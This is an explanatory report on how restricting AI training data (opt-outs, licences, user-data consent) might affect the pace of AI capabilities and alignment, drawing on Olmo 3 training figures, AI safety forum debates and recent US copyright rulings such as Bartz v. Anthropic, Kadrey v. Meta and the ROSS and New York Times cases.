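# Restricting AI training data: effects on the pace of capabilities and on alignment

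## What is a training-data restriction, and what does it restrict?

A training-data restriction is a rule about which data a developer may use to train an AI model. A legislature or court can impose one, a website or publisher can ask for one, and a developer can adopt one as its own policy. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) point out in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* that legal and regulatory work on the subject has mostly dealt with harm to consumers and creators, such as privacy breaches and copyright infringement. Some people who want more time for AI safety are interested in these rules because modern AI models learn nearly everything they can do from data, so less data might mean slower progress. Whether a restriction would slow progress depends heavily on which data it removes and what developers use that data for.

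### The stages of training

Training a large language model starts with pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage. Software splits a collection of text into tokens, units somewhat shorter than an English word on average. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability of the actual next token. After trillions of these steps, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal about how people argue, because all of these help with prediction. Developers call the result a base model, which continues text well but answers questions unreliably.

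The companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, disclose little about how much text they use for training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, describes transparency about training data as limited and inconsistent. The best evidence comes from a family of smaller models built by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle that published everything about them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these models and gives the amount of data used at every stage of training.

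The Olmo 3 team pretrained its model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, roughly the length of 45 million novels. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 76 percent. Academic PDFs made up 14 percent, and code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software, made up 7 percent. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.04 percent. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Building the base model used over 90 percent of all the computing. Olmo 3 is a modest model by current standards. Qwen 3, a Chinese model of similar size, was trained on about six times as many tokens.

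Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant, using far less data. In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers, by the same next-token method. The larger Olmo 3 reasoning model trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Developers also fine-tune on preference data, usually human judgements of which of several answers is better. This training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For this step, Olmo 3 used 200,000 prompts, each with a pair of answers.

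In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries things and gets a reward for results. Ettinger and colleagues used only about 105,000 prompts for this stage. Their model wrote several answers to each problem, and a checker scored each answer by comparing it with a known solution, running the code against tests, or having another model grade it. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average. If all the answers to a problem scored the same, the model could learn nothing from them, so the software dropped the problem. The "data" at this stage is a problem plus a way of checking answers to it, which developers call an RL environment. The model writes most of the text it learns from.

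Many developers now blur these boundaries by adding a "midtraining" stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a smaller, carefully chosen collection. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that this collection runs to hundreds of billions of tokens for the leading coding models, and that much of it consists of records of AI agents at work. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the total, and raised the average mathematics score of the smaller of the two Olmo models from 23.5 to 59.8. Some of that gain is probably due to format, since the midtraining data included worked tasks, and Ettinger and colleagues warn that such data has an outsized effect on test scores. Even so, a dataset's share of the tokens is a poor guide to how much losing it would hurt a developer.

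### Capabilities and alignment

Capabilities are what a model can do, for good or ill, such as prove a theorem, fix a bug or plan a burglary. Alignment is how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend, without harmful aims of its own. A model can be strong on one and weak on the other. Training data may not divide as neatly into web text for capabilities and human feedback for alignment, so that division may be a poor basis for restricting only the web text.

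Training data doesn't sort well into data for capabilities and data for alignment. While choosing their fine-tuning data, Ettinger and colleagues took a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples and tested the effect of adding one other dataset at a time. Everyday chat requests raised the score on a test of following explicit instructions from 35.7 to 48.8, and that test is about as close as a standard benchmark gets to measuring whether a model does what the user intends. The same requests raised the score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, from 52.4 to 58.3, and lowered one coding score from 35.4 to 28.7. These were small trial runs, so the exact sizes don't deserve much weight, and part of the gain may come from the answers, which a stronger model had written, but the chat data clearly affected both instruction following and capabilities.

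Preference data has a similar history. Developers first used it to bring a model's behaviour closer to human values, and the Olmo team used it to improve reasoning. They had a strong model and a very weak one answer the same requests, then trained Olmo 3 to prefer the strong model's answers, without any human judge. On a development version of the smaller model, this raised the average over ten tests from 70.3 to 72.9. Fine-tuning directly on the strong model's answers had lowered the average to 64.5, so the gain came from the comparison between strong and weak answers. Pretraining text also serves both purposes, though this is harder to measure. For example, a model can learn from a novel how sentences work and what people resent.

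### Scraped works and user data

Developers who offer general-purpose models in the European Union have to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the sources that the summary covers, including public datasets, private datasets, data scraped from online sources, user data and synthetic data (text that a model wrote or rewrote). Most of the argument about restrictions concerns two of these sources.

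Scraped works are text, images and other works that developers copy from the web or from book collections without asking each owner. Developers use them mostly for pretraining, because no other source provides trillions of tokens. User data consists of the prompts, chats, ratings and corrections that people produce by using a product, along with the records of an AI agent's work for them. Developers use it mostly for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where they need to know what people ask for and whether they liked the result.

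Olmo 3's developers, for example, had no mass-market chatbot to collect data from, so they used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. WildChat supplied about 3 percent of the fine-tuning examples, 20 percent of the preference prompts and 7 percent of the reinforcement learning prompts. Users contributed only the questions in the fine-tuning and preference sets, because other models wrote the answers, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users can collect much more than questions.

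Ettinger and colleagues trained a filter to choose web pages for Olmo 3's pretraining, and their examples of good text included WildChat conversations, so user data helped determine which scraped works were used. The answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 came from models such as DeepSeek R1, whose makers have not published their pretraining data. Scraped text can therefore reach a model through another model's writing, which a rule on direct copying alone would not cover.

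### Restrictions in order of strength

The mildest rule for scraped works requires developers to honour opt-outs, so they may use a work unless its owner objects. Site owners usually object through robots.txt, a small file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* that it takes steps to find and apply such signals in public web datasets. But the site's owner controls robots.txt, so a novelist can't use it to protect a chapter that someone else has posted on another site.

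A somewhat stronger rule requires developers to obtain their copies lawfully, so a company may scan a printed book it has bought but may not download the same book from a pirate library. OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which sites to exclude. Anthropic (2026) reports in its training summary for Claude Opus 5 that its crawler respects paywalls, password protection and CAPTCHAs. These are the companies' own accounts, but they are consistent with the experience of the Olmo team, whose crawler gathered 238 million academic PDFs even though it obeyed robots.txt and bypassed no paywalls.

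Requiring a licence is a much bigger step than letting owners opt out, because developers can no longer use the work of owners who never respond, and most web text belongs to such owners. Olmo 3's final pretraining mix held 3.15 billion web documents, and a developer would have to find somebody with the right to license each one. The strictest of these rules allows only open-licence text, meaning text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. Developers then can't buy access to more text, even from owners who would gladly sell it.

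Rules for user data have fewer levels of strictness. Under opt-out, a company may train on a person's chats unless that person objects. Under opt-in, it may do so only if the person agrees, and a ban forbids it even then. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the training mix for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include data that users have explicitly permitted for training, which is close to opt-in, along with feedback and bug reports. As with scraped works, the largest change is from opt-out to opt-in, because the company can no longer treat silence as permission, and many people never open the settings page.

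In this report, a rule counts as a strong limit if it allows pretraining only on licensed or open-licence works, and training on user data only when users opt in. This is the version that could plausibly affect the pace of AI progress.

### What each rule would remove from one imagined model

Suppose a company pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 6 trillion come from ordinary web pages whose owners have said nothing about AI training, and 1 trillion come from sites that have opted out. Another half a trillion each come from pirate libraries, books the company bought and scanned, and publishers it has contracts with. The remaining 1.5 trillion are open-licence text, such as old books, government documents and freely licensed code. These shares are invented. Ettinger and colleagues sort their tokens by source, not legal status, so even the Olmo data doesn't provide real figures.

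| Rule, each added to those above it | What the rule removes | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | 10 trillion |
| Honour opt-outs | Pages from sites that object | 9 trillion |
| Require lawful copies | Books and papers from pirate libraries | 8.5 trillion |
| Require a licence | Silent web pages; bought books with no training licence | 2 trillion |
| Open-licence text only | Works under contract with publishers | 1.5 trillion |

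Different shares would change every figure in the last column, but most reasonable choices would still show a sharp drop at the licence requirement. The size of that drop depends on the market for licences, because two trillion tokens is what the company can use on the day the rule takes effect, and it could then buy more licences. It could not do that under the open-licence rule.

Suppose the same company also has 3 million examples for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Paid contractors and other models produced 2 million of them, and users produced the other million. Of the user examples, 100,000 came from people who object to training, 800,000 from people who never touched the setting, and 100,000 from people who agreed. An opt-out rule removes the examples from people who object. An opt-in rule also removes the 800,000 from people who never touched the setting, and a ban removes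 all 1 million. No rule about user data affects the pretraining text or the other 2 million examples, and a licence rule that covers only scraped works doesn't remove any of the user examples.

### Data as one of three inputs

Data is one of three inputs that make AI models better. The others are computing power (usually called "compute") and algorithms, which here means the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this standard picture: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data."

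Training compute, dataset size and algorithmic efficiency have all been growing fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year and training datasets about 2.5-fold. It also cites a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2 to 6 each year.

A data restriction limits one of these and leaves the other two free to grow. If the supply of text froze tomorrow and the other trends held, developers would still have the equivalent of 10 to 30 times more compute each year (5 times 2, up to 5 times 6). That overstates what they would gain, because extra compute helps less when the amount of text doesn't grow with it. To estimate the delay, one would mainly need to know how much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining is particularly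 sensitive to policies that affect access to data, which supports the view that restriction would slow progress. But the report also says that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use, where scraped text matters less.

Data is also harder to restrict than compute. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, while copies of a dataset can be in a thousand. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that one developer's use of data doesn't use it up, that it is often impossible to keep others from using it, that it is easy to copy, and that models can increasingly generate more. The supply isn't fixed either. *The Data Crunch* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants faster American AI development, argues that leading laboratories have already used much of the easily accessible data and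 that copyright suits make the rest riskier to use. It proposes that the US government open its own records to AI developers. Works that federal employees write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States, so many of those records could be used even under a rule that allowed only openly licensed data.

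## Why would anyone limit data to make AI safer, and why do others object?

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think that capabilities are advancing faster than the methods for keeping powerful models under control, and that almost any delay would give those methods time to catch up. By 2022 artists were already campaigning for limits on training data for their own reasons, and some people in AI safety wondered whether to join them. The AI safety debate took place mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites where many AI safety researchers write. The arguments are mostly short posts and comments that rely on reasoning and contain very few measurements.

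### More time, and a share of the money

In 2022 a LessWrong member asked whether the law should require AI developers to license their training data, which would leave them with much less text and make their models less capable. The member suggested establishing this requirement through a lawsuit by artists who believed that OpenAI had violated their rights by training its image generator, DALL-E 2, on their pictures. Lawsuits in the United States are expensive, but a rich donor could pay for the artists' case, as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for one against the gossip site Gawker. If the artists won, the precedent might bind every developer.

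Around the end of 2023, after the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles, another forum member argued that requiring developers to get consent for all training on copyrighted work would spread some of the profits of automation more widely, much as a robot tax or a universal basic income would. Creators could set their own price and earn income from their work. Workers in a trade could also organise and refuse to sell, so automation would go ahead only where firms and consumers gained more than the workers lost.

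That is probably too hopeful, because a developer may need only the few people in a trade who do sell. The money and the delay are also hard to get together, because creators earn a share of the profits only when developers buy their work, and developers can then train on it. Most of the delay would have to come from owners who refuse to sell or can't be found, and from the time it takes to negotiate with the rest.

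### Paying for other people's lawsuits

*Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a 2023 request for donations on Manifund, sets out a detailed plan of this kind. It was written by Remmelt Ellen, who had run programmes at AI Safety Camp, which trains new researchers. Ellen believes that learning to control very powerful AI would take many decades at the current pace, and may be impossible. Slowing the companies down would give researchers time to find safe methods or to establish that none exist. He prefers lawsuits to new regulation because an injunction (a court order to stop doing something) requires neither a new law nor an international agreement. Courts also deal with damage that has already happened, so plaintiffs don't have to convince a judge that AI might kill everyone.

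Ellen wanted to start with data because he counted more than 25 organisations already acting for people whose data AI companies had used, and because he thought copyright and privacy violations fairly easy to prove, particularly in the European Union. He asked for $40,000 to cover six months of his own pay and listed four other uses for funding, including early research for a European copyright case. The whole list comes to $218,000. Delaying the leading companies by even a week would be worth far more than that, but most of the money would pay for preparation, and Ellen expected this kind of litigation to cost millions. He also warned that a badly prepared case could fail and set a precedent in the companies' favour.

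A year later, Remmelt (2024) was still recommending this approach in *Remmelt's Quick takes*, listing the Concept Art Association and the European Guild for AI Regulation among good places to donate for anyone who wants to restrict AI companies. Both groups lobby in the EU against data scraping.

One defender of such lawsuits compared them to a fight over a coal plant. A climate group opposes the plant because of its carbon emissions, while the neighbours oppose it because it would spoil their view and the builder hasn't obtained proper planning permission. The defender argued that the climate group should support the neighbours' lawsuit even though it doesn't care about the view, because the lawsuit delays the builder, costs it money, and may end the project. But the builder might move the plant to the next valley, which would satisfy the neighbours without helping the climate. The defender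 answered that new sites are hard to find. The effect of the lawsuits on AI similarly depends on how easily developers can find other data or pay for the data they already use.

*We are fighting a shared battle* makes a broader case for an alliance. The essay traces both the present harms of AI and the risk of extinction to the choice to keep developing and deploying more powerful systems, so both would end if people stopped. But a company that buys a licence for its training data can still develop and deploy those systems. *What are ways to prevent development of dangerous AI?* recommends funding lawsuits by creators and privacy advocates, among other measures such as giving auditors the power to block unsafe AI products. The auditors would have a much more direct effect on dangerous models than the lawsuits would.

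### Barnett's case against the alliance

Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, responded to the artists' campaign in its early days. Digital artists had just staged a mass protest on ArtStation, a site where they show their work, and some people were reportedly planning to hire a lobbyist. "Neo-luddites" is Barnett's name for people who oppose AI to protect their livelihoods, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. A commenter, c.trout, objected that the label suggests an irrational fear of technology. Barnett agreed that more time would be good and didn't mind telling artists that one wants a delay for different reasons, but he opposed helping them pass their laws.

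He first argues that data is only one input to AI progress, so whether a law helps depends on what it blocks and what it leaves alone. He mentions that lifting a restriction later could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, but this isn't his main worry.

Barnett's main worry is that data restrictions would be poorly targeted. Artists want to protect their work and income, and a law written for that purpose will slow the dangerous parts of AI development only by coincidence. He adds that a shortage of data will lead to different kinds of AI than a shortage of compute, and some kinds are easier to align than others. He would rather wait for rules designed to slow dangerous technology more than safety technology. The targeting argument is good for image generators, since a model that can imitate a painter's style is no closer to breaking into a computer network. It is weaker for language models,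 because the same scraped pages that teach a model to write stories also help it write code.

Barnett also worries about lock-in, because he thinks it is easier to choose good rules at the start than to replace bad ones later. He gives no example, but publishers who earned money from licences would surely fight a reform that threatened it, and legislators who had passed one AI law might feel they had dealt with the subject. However, a copyright law wouldn't prevent a later law on compute or safety testing. A commenter called Dzoldzaya also doubted that safety advocates can choose the rules at all. In Dzoldzaya's view, they will at best be one of many interest groups with a say, so they should support anything better than nothing, counting the risk of lock-in among its disadvantages.

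Barnett finally argues that alignment itself may need the data. He imagines Congress rewriting copyright law so that commercial models can learn only from very freely licensed material, such as public domain works. Talking to such a model might be like talking to someone from more than 95 years ago. Today, a laboratory can usually get a dataset it wants for alignment unless the data is private, but under the new law it might not be able to. Barnett admits that nobody knows yet which data will matter for alignment, and he takes this as a reason not to let an unrelated campaign decide which data stays available.

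His example is the strictest possible law, but artists were mostly asking for something milder. According to c.trout, they wanted developers to ask permission, pay, or both, and nobody was proposing to ban scraping ordinary text that isn't art. If developers could buy licences, a model wouldn't have to sound like somebody from the 1920s, and a lab could pay for a small dataset it needed for alignment. Licensing the writing of millions of ordinary people would be much harder, and Quintin Pope, another commenter, thought that this was the writing that mattered. In his view, current language models pick up human values mainly by imitating people, so training on fewer people's writing would make the imitation less robust and deny many people any influence on the values of powerful AI.

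### The five-year exception in 2026

Barnett makes an exception if very powerful AI is less than five years away. In that case, he thinks there may be little to do except help vaguely friendly groups pass badly designed rules, which would be "desperate, but sensible". If there is more time, he expects better chances to regulate AI openly to prevent human extinction.

Barnett's five years end in December 2027 if counted from his post. By his own reasoning, anyone who expects very powerful AI by then should think that safety advocates ought to have joined the artists in 2022. If the five years are counted from October 2026, they end in late 2031. Many people expect powerful AI before then, so his exception may well apply now.

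It is less useful than it looks, though, because a slow law can achieve less when time is short. Suppose powerful AI is four years away and a new copyright law takes three years to pass and survive legal challenges. The law would then restrict developers for one year, and they would probably keep the models they had already trained. An injunction could work faster, but only if a judge granted one before the end of a long case.

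The exception also assumes that there is nothing better to do, but that has changed since 2022. Campaigners now protest explicitly against superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which is the open approach Barnett hoped for. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that these protests can attract only a limited number of people, partly because their demands are so hedged, and that the movement needs a coalition with broader appeal. This is a decent argument for working with artists to build political strength. But the data laws artists want would still take just as long, which is probably too long for someone who expects powerful AI in two or three years.

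### Harder for alignment, compared with what?

A commenter called scasper replied to Barnett that a law should be judged by its differential effect, meaning how much it slows capabilities compared with how much it slows or helps alignment. Showing that the law would make alignment research harder isn't enough, because almost any restriction on AI research will get in the way of some alignment research.

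Limiting training data increases the share of alignment research finished before powerful AI arrives only if it slows capabilities more than it slows alignment research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that powerful AI is six years away and the research needed to align it would take eight years, so three-quarters of that research will be ready in time. If a law makes both kinds of research a quarter slower, powerful AI arrives after eight years, but the alignment research takes almost eleven, so three-quarters of it is still ready in time. Alignment researchers gain nothing, although governments gain two years to prepare. If the law instead slows capabilities by a quarter and alignment research by only a tenth, 90 percent of the alignment research will be ready in time.

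scasper ends the comment by asking for a concrete story in which a law like the one Barnett imagines would set back alignment researchers more than capabilities researchers. The sentence before that reads, "Alignment researchers are definitely the ones that are differentially data-hungry." This would concede Barnett's point, and the rest of the comment makes sense only if scasper meant the opposite, so a "not" is almost certainly missing after "definitely".

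Nobody replied directly to the challenge, but such a story is possible. The Allen Institute published the training data for Olmo 3, so outside researchers can trace the model's bad behaviour back to the text that may have caused it. If developers had to license their training text, a non-profit laboratory might be unable to afford enough of it, and publishers would be unlikely to let the laboratory release the text it did license. The largest companies could pay for licences and would not need to publish their data. Frontier models would then arrive slightly later, but outside researchers would lose some of their best material. It is hard to say how much this would matter, because much alignment research takes place inside the large companies or uses existing models.

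Lauro Langosco, another commenter, thought the balance clearly favoured restriction. He said any strong limit would first slow capabilities, while its effects on alignment were more speculative and probably weaker. He accepted that forbidding companies to collect data from chatbot users for fine-tuning might be bad, but artists weren't lobbying for that. Jsevillamol similarly expected the most useful data for alignment to be scores and direct feedback, which are mostly private already, so stronger copyright wouldn't affect them. But Jsevillamol also thought stronger copyright could backfire. Hardly anyone was trying to make money by assembling training datasets, because copyright in them was so hard to enforce. With better enforcement, companies might find it worthwhile to build and sell large, carefully chosen datasets, which would help capabilities.

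A law could also slow progress without making text scarce. According to scasper, even a law that affected only image generators would reduce the income of companies that also do riskier work, discourage new companies from starting, and set precedents for other kinds of AI. The lost income would matter only if images brought in a substantial part of those companies' income. The precedents could matter more, because a court that required a licence for training on pictures would have trouble justifying a different rule for text.

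Vanessa Kosoy's comment under Barnett's post suggests that a stricter limit isn't always a safer one. She thinks that current algorithms lack some key ingredients of general intelligence, but that with enough data and compute they might produce it anyway by brute force, much as evolution produced humans. The result would probably be unaligned. Say that this takes 100 units of resources. With the right algorithms, somebody could build powerful AI for 30 units without trying to align it, or an aligned version for 40. (The numbers are invented. Kosoy guesses only at their order.)

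A limit between 40 and 100 units would then be ideal, because it would rule out brute force but leave enough data for the aligned version. A limit between 30 and 40 would be dangerous, because developers could build only the unaligned version. A limit below 30 would stop everyone and buy time, but a government that relaxed it gradually would pass through the dangerous range. Kosoy called her overall conclusion uncertain, and no one has a good way to tell where a strong data limit would fall on this scale. Other forum members worried that scarce text would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which they considered riskier.

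### Slow courts, annoyed laboratories and satisfied creators

Other critics accepted the aim but doubted the tactics. Lawsuits are slow, and companies can appeal for years. One critic asked whether any of the cases could finish within 6 to 12 months, and thought further money should go to campaigns for a global moratorium on the most advanced AI. Ellen replied that treaties are even slower. Governments took from 1946 to 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas many lawsuits can run at once, each with only a few parties. He may be right, but lawsuits could still be too slow.

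Lawsuits could also damage relations with the laboratories, where some employees share the critics' fears about AI. On Manifund, a commenter named J C asked how suing companies could cause less conflict than cooperating with them. J C thought cooperation had won safety advocates trust, chances to explain their arguments in depth, and some direct power over decisions. Ellen replied that suing companies is routine, and that the laboratories had relied far more on the safety community's money, recruits and ideas when they were new. The damage probably depends on who sues. People at OpenAI have little reason to blame safety researchers for a newspaper's lawsuit, but they might well blame them for one funded by safety donors.

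The most serious tactical objection is that if AI companies paid royalties, many artists and writers might be content, and the companies would carry on using the same data at somewhat higher cost. Ellen disagreed, saying that creators want companies to ask for their consent as well as pay them. This difference is crucial for the pace of AI, because creators who refuse to sell can withhold their work even from a company that could pay almost any price. But according to c.trout, artists were asking for consent "and/or" compensation, so at least some of them would presumably accept payment alone.

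### A test in four quantities

Whether a data limit makes AI safer overall depends on four quantities:

- **Delay (D):** how many months later models reach a given dangerous level of capability because of the limit.
- **Alignment loss (L):** how much the limit raises the risk of catastrophe by taking away data that helps to align models or to study them.
- **Alignment gain (G):** how much the limit lowers that risk by leading developers to build models that are easier to align.
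- **Value of time (V):** how much the risk falls for each month of delay, given what researchers and governments would do with the month.

If L, G and V are in percentage points of risk, the limit lowers the total risk by D × V + G − L. Suppose that each month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 points and that a limit delays dangerous models by six months, which lowers the chance by 1.2 points. If the alignment loss exceeds the alignment gain by 2 points, the limit raises the total risk by 0.8 points. It would have to cause more than ten months of delay to lower the risk.

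Barnett suspects L could be larger than D × V, and Langosco thinks L is small, but neither estimated any of the four quantities. V is the hardest to estimate, and it may not be positive. A month of delay is worth little if the important alignment research has to wait for more capable models, because the limit delays those models too. The month could do harm if a less careful developer used it to catch up.

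## Which limits apply today, and are they obeyed?

A company in the United States can probably train a model on published text without asking the owners if it obtains its copies lawfully. Two trial judges in California ruled roughly that way in 2025, but no appeals court has decided the question for generative AI. A judge in New York is now considering it in a case over millions of works. The European Union lets owners opt out, and Japan allows most training even if owners object. All of these limits are weak, and some developers have still broken them.

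### Fair use and its four factors

US copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy their works. Developers copy a work when they download it and again when they feed it to a model, so they need either permission or an exception. The exception they rely on is fair use. Judges decide each claim of fair use on its own facts, weighing four factors that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

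1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value

No formula combines the four fair use factors, but the first and fourth usually matter most. Under the first, judges ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose and doesn't simply replace the original. A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel to criticize the writing has a different purpose from the novelist. A website that posts the whole novel serves the same purpose as the original and reduces its sales, so it fails on both factors. The second factor gives more protection to fiction than to factual writing, but judges rarely give it much weight.

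Copying a whole work can be fair use. Google scanned entire books to build a search engine that showed readers only short snippets, and in 2015 the federal appeals court for New York held that this was fair use. AI developers rely heavily on that case because they also copy whole works and usually show the public no part of them.

### Two wins for AI companies in California

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies of millions of books. It had also bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on each use: the training, the scanning and the keeping of pirated copies.

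*A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), an analysis by the New York law firm Sher Tremonte, explains Alsup's reasoning. He called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person who reads books, remembers their themes and style, and then writes something new. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic replaced each paper copy with a digital one and didn't share it. Keeping the pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic wanted a permanent library of "all the books in the world" and kept copies even after deciding not to train on them, although it could have bought them. Alsup did not decide whether a company may download a pirated book solely to train on it.

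The authors and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, calling it the largest in a copyright class action. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and the copies made from them. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying, so they can still sue over what Claude writes or anything Anthropic does in future. Sher Tremonte points out that Anthropic's liability grew with the number of books it had pirated, not with how advanced its models were.

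The authors' victory is discouraging for anyone hoping that lawsuits will slow AI. They won a huge sum, but a company can avoid a similar bill by buying its books, which Alsup's ruling lets it train on. The cost might matter to a small developer, but a frontier company would lose very little text.

In the same month and court, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria agreed that the training was transformative, and the authors had presented hardly any evidence that it hurt their sales. But he thought that authors with better evidence would often win. *Publishers versus AI* (Tobitt, 2025) quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine" that fair use would cover a tool that earns billions while producing endless competing works.

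Lawyers call this kind of harm market dilution. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 romance novels, and its customers then use the model to publish a million new ones. None of the new books copies a sentence from the old ones, but readers have limited time and money, so human novelists sell fewer books. Judges have traditionally asked whether a copy replaces the original work, and here no new book replaces a particular old one. Chhabria would count the lost sales anyway. If other judges follow him, training on novels could often be illegal, while training on physics papers might remain legal because a model's output is less likely to compete with them.

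Meta won even though its books were pirated, while Anthropic settled over its piracy for $1.5 billion. The requirement to obtain copies lawfully is therefore less firm than that settlement suggests. The rulings in both cases come from trial judges, and other judges don't have to follow them.

### A loss for a search tool

The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Court opinions have no copyright, but Westlaw's editors write short summaries of the legal points in them, called headnotes. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), ROSS asked for a licence to Westlaw's content and Thomson Reuters refused. ROSS then paid another company to prepare about 25,000 training memos. The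 memos paired legal questions, written using thousands of headnotes, with passages from court opinions.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* reports that only the second factor, the nature of the copied work, favored ROSS, because headnotes are mostly factual. ROSS had copied whole headnotes and used them to build a rival to Westlaw.

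ROSS argued that it never showed the headnotes to users and copied them only as a step in training. The judges considered the finished product instead, and found ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best" because both companies wanted to help people find relevant law. They also noted that ROSS could have made its training questions from the free court opinions. ROSS used the headnotes because they made the work easier, but National Law Review quotes the court as saying that "ease is not a justification for copying".

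The court counted two kinds of market harm, because ROSS threatened both Westlaw's own business and a developing market in licences for AI training data. Thomson Reuters had never licensed its headnotes for training, but it had used them to train its own AI tools, and the court thought the company was entitled to enter that market later. This reasoning looks somewhat circular, since owners lose licence fees only if developers need a licence. Still, every licensing deal a publisher signs makes it easier to show that such a market exists, so developers who pay for some text may weaken their case for using other text without a licence.

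ROSS's tool searched about 10 million court opinions and returned existing passages, and the judges said they were not deciding cases about generative models, which write new text. A company that trains a chatbot on novels and news can also argue that it has no free substitute for them, whereas ROSS could have used the court opinions. That defence would be harder to make if somebody built an excellent chatbot from open-licence text alone.

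### The case against OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. The case now combines 12 lawsuits, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts aren't in dispute. The news organisations filed their opposition in late October. Stein had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

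The US government has taken OpenAI's side. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's views on a case between other parties. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the statement. The department argues that training is highly transformative, because OpenAI copies an article to learn statistical patterns in language, while the newspaper published it to inform readers. A model may still infringe by reproducing an article in its answers, but the department says judges should consider that separately from training. IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reports that the department also calls Chhabria's approach to market harm "deeply flawed".

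Part of the department's argument is that compulsory licences would at least hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals that don't consistently respect US copyright. The department adds that perhaps only the largest companies could afford to pay. People who want data limits for the sake of safety expect much the same slowdown in AI and welcome it. But the department doesn't estimate how large the slowdown would be, and it takes no position on whether licensing on this scale is feasible. Its statement isn't binding on Stein, as Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* notes, but it does show that the present administration is unlikely to support a licence requirement.

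The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, filed a brief on the other side. It denies that training is transformative and says a robust market in training licences already exists. It relies on a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph. The Court held that licensing the portrait to a magazine served much the same purpose as licensing the photograph, even though Warhol had changed the photograph's appearance.

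Much may depend on how Stein describes the purpose of OpenAI's copying. If he looks only at training, the purpose is to find patterns in language, which isn't a newspaper's purpose. If he looks at the finished product, as the Third Circuit did with ROSS, then ChatGPT and the New York Times both answer people's questions about the news. This overlap in purpose is clearer for recent news articles than for most of the web. For example, a chatbot that helps a programmer fix a bug doesn't obviously compete with the old forum posts it learned from.

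Stein could also rule differently on training and on what ChatGPT reproduces in its answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, thinks that training was probably fair use. But Rijo reports that it objects to ChatGPT fetching current web pages and reproducing them in its answers. A ruling along those lines could earn publishers a good deal of money, but it would hardly slow the development of more capable models, because OpenAI could keep training on everything it has.

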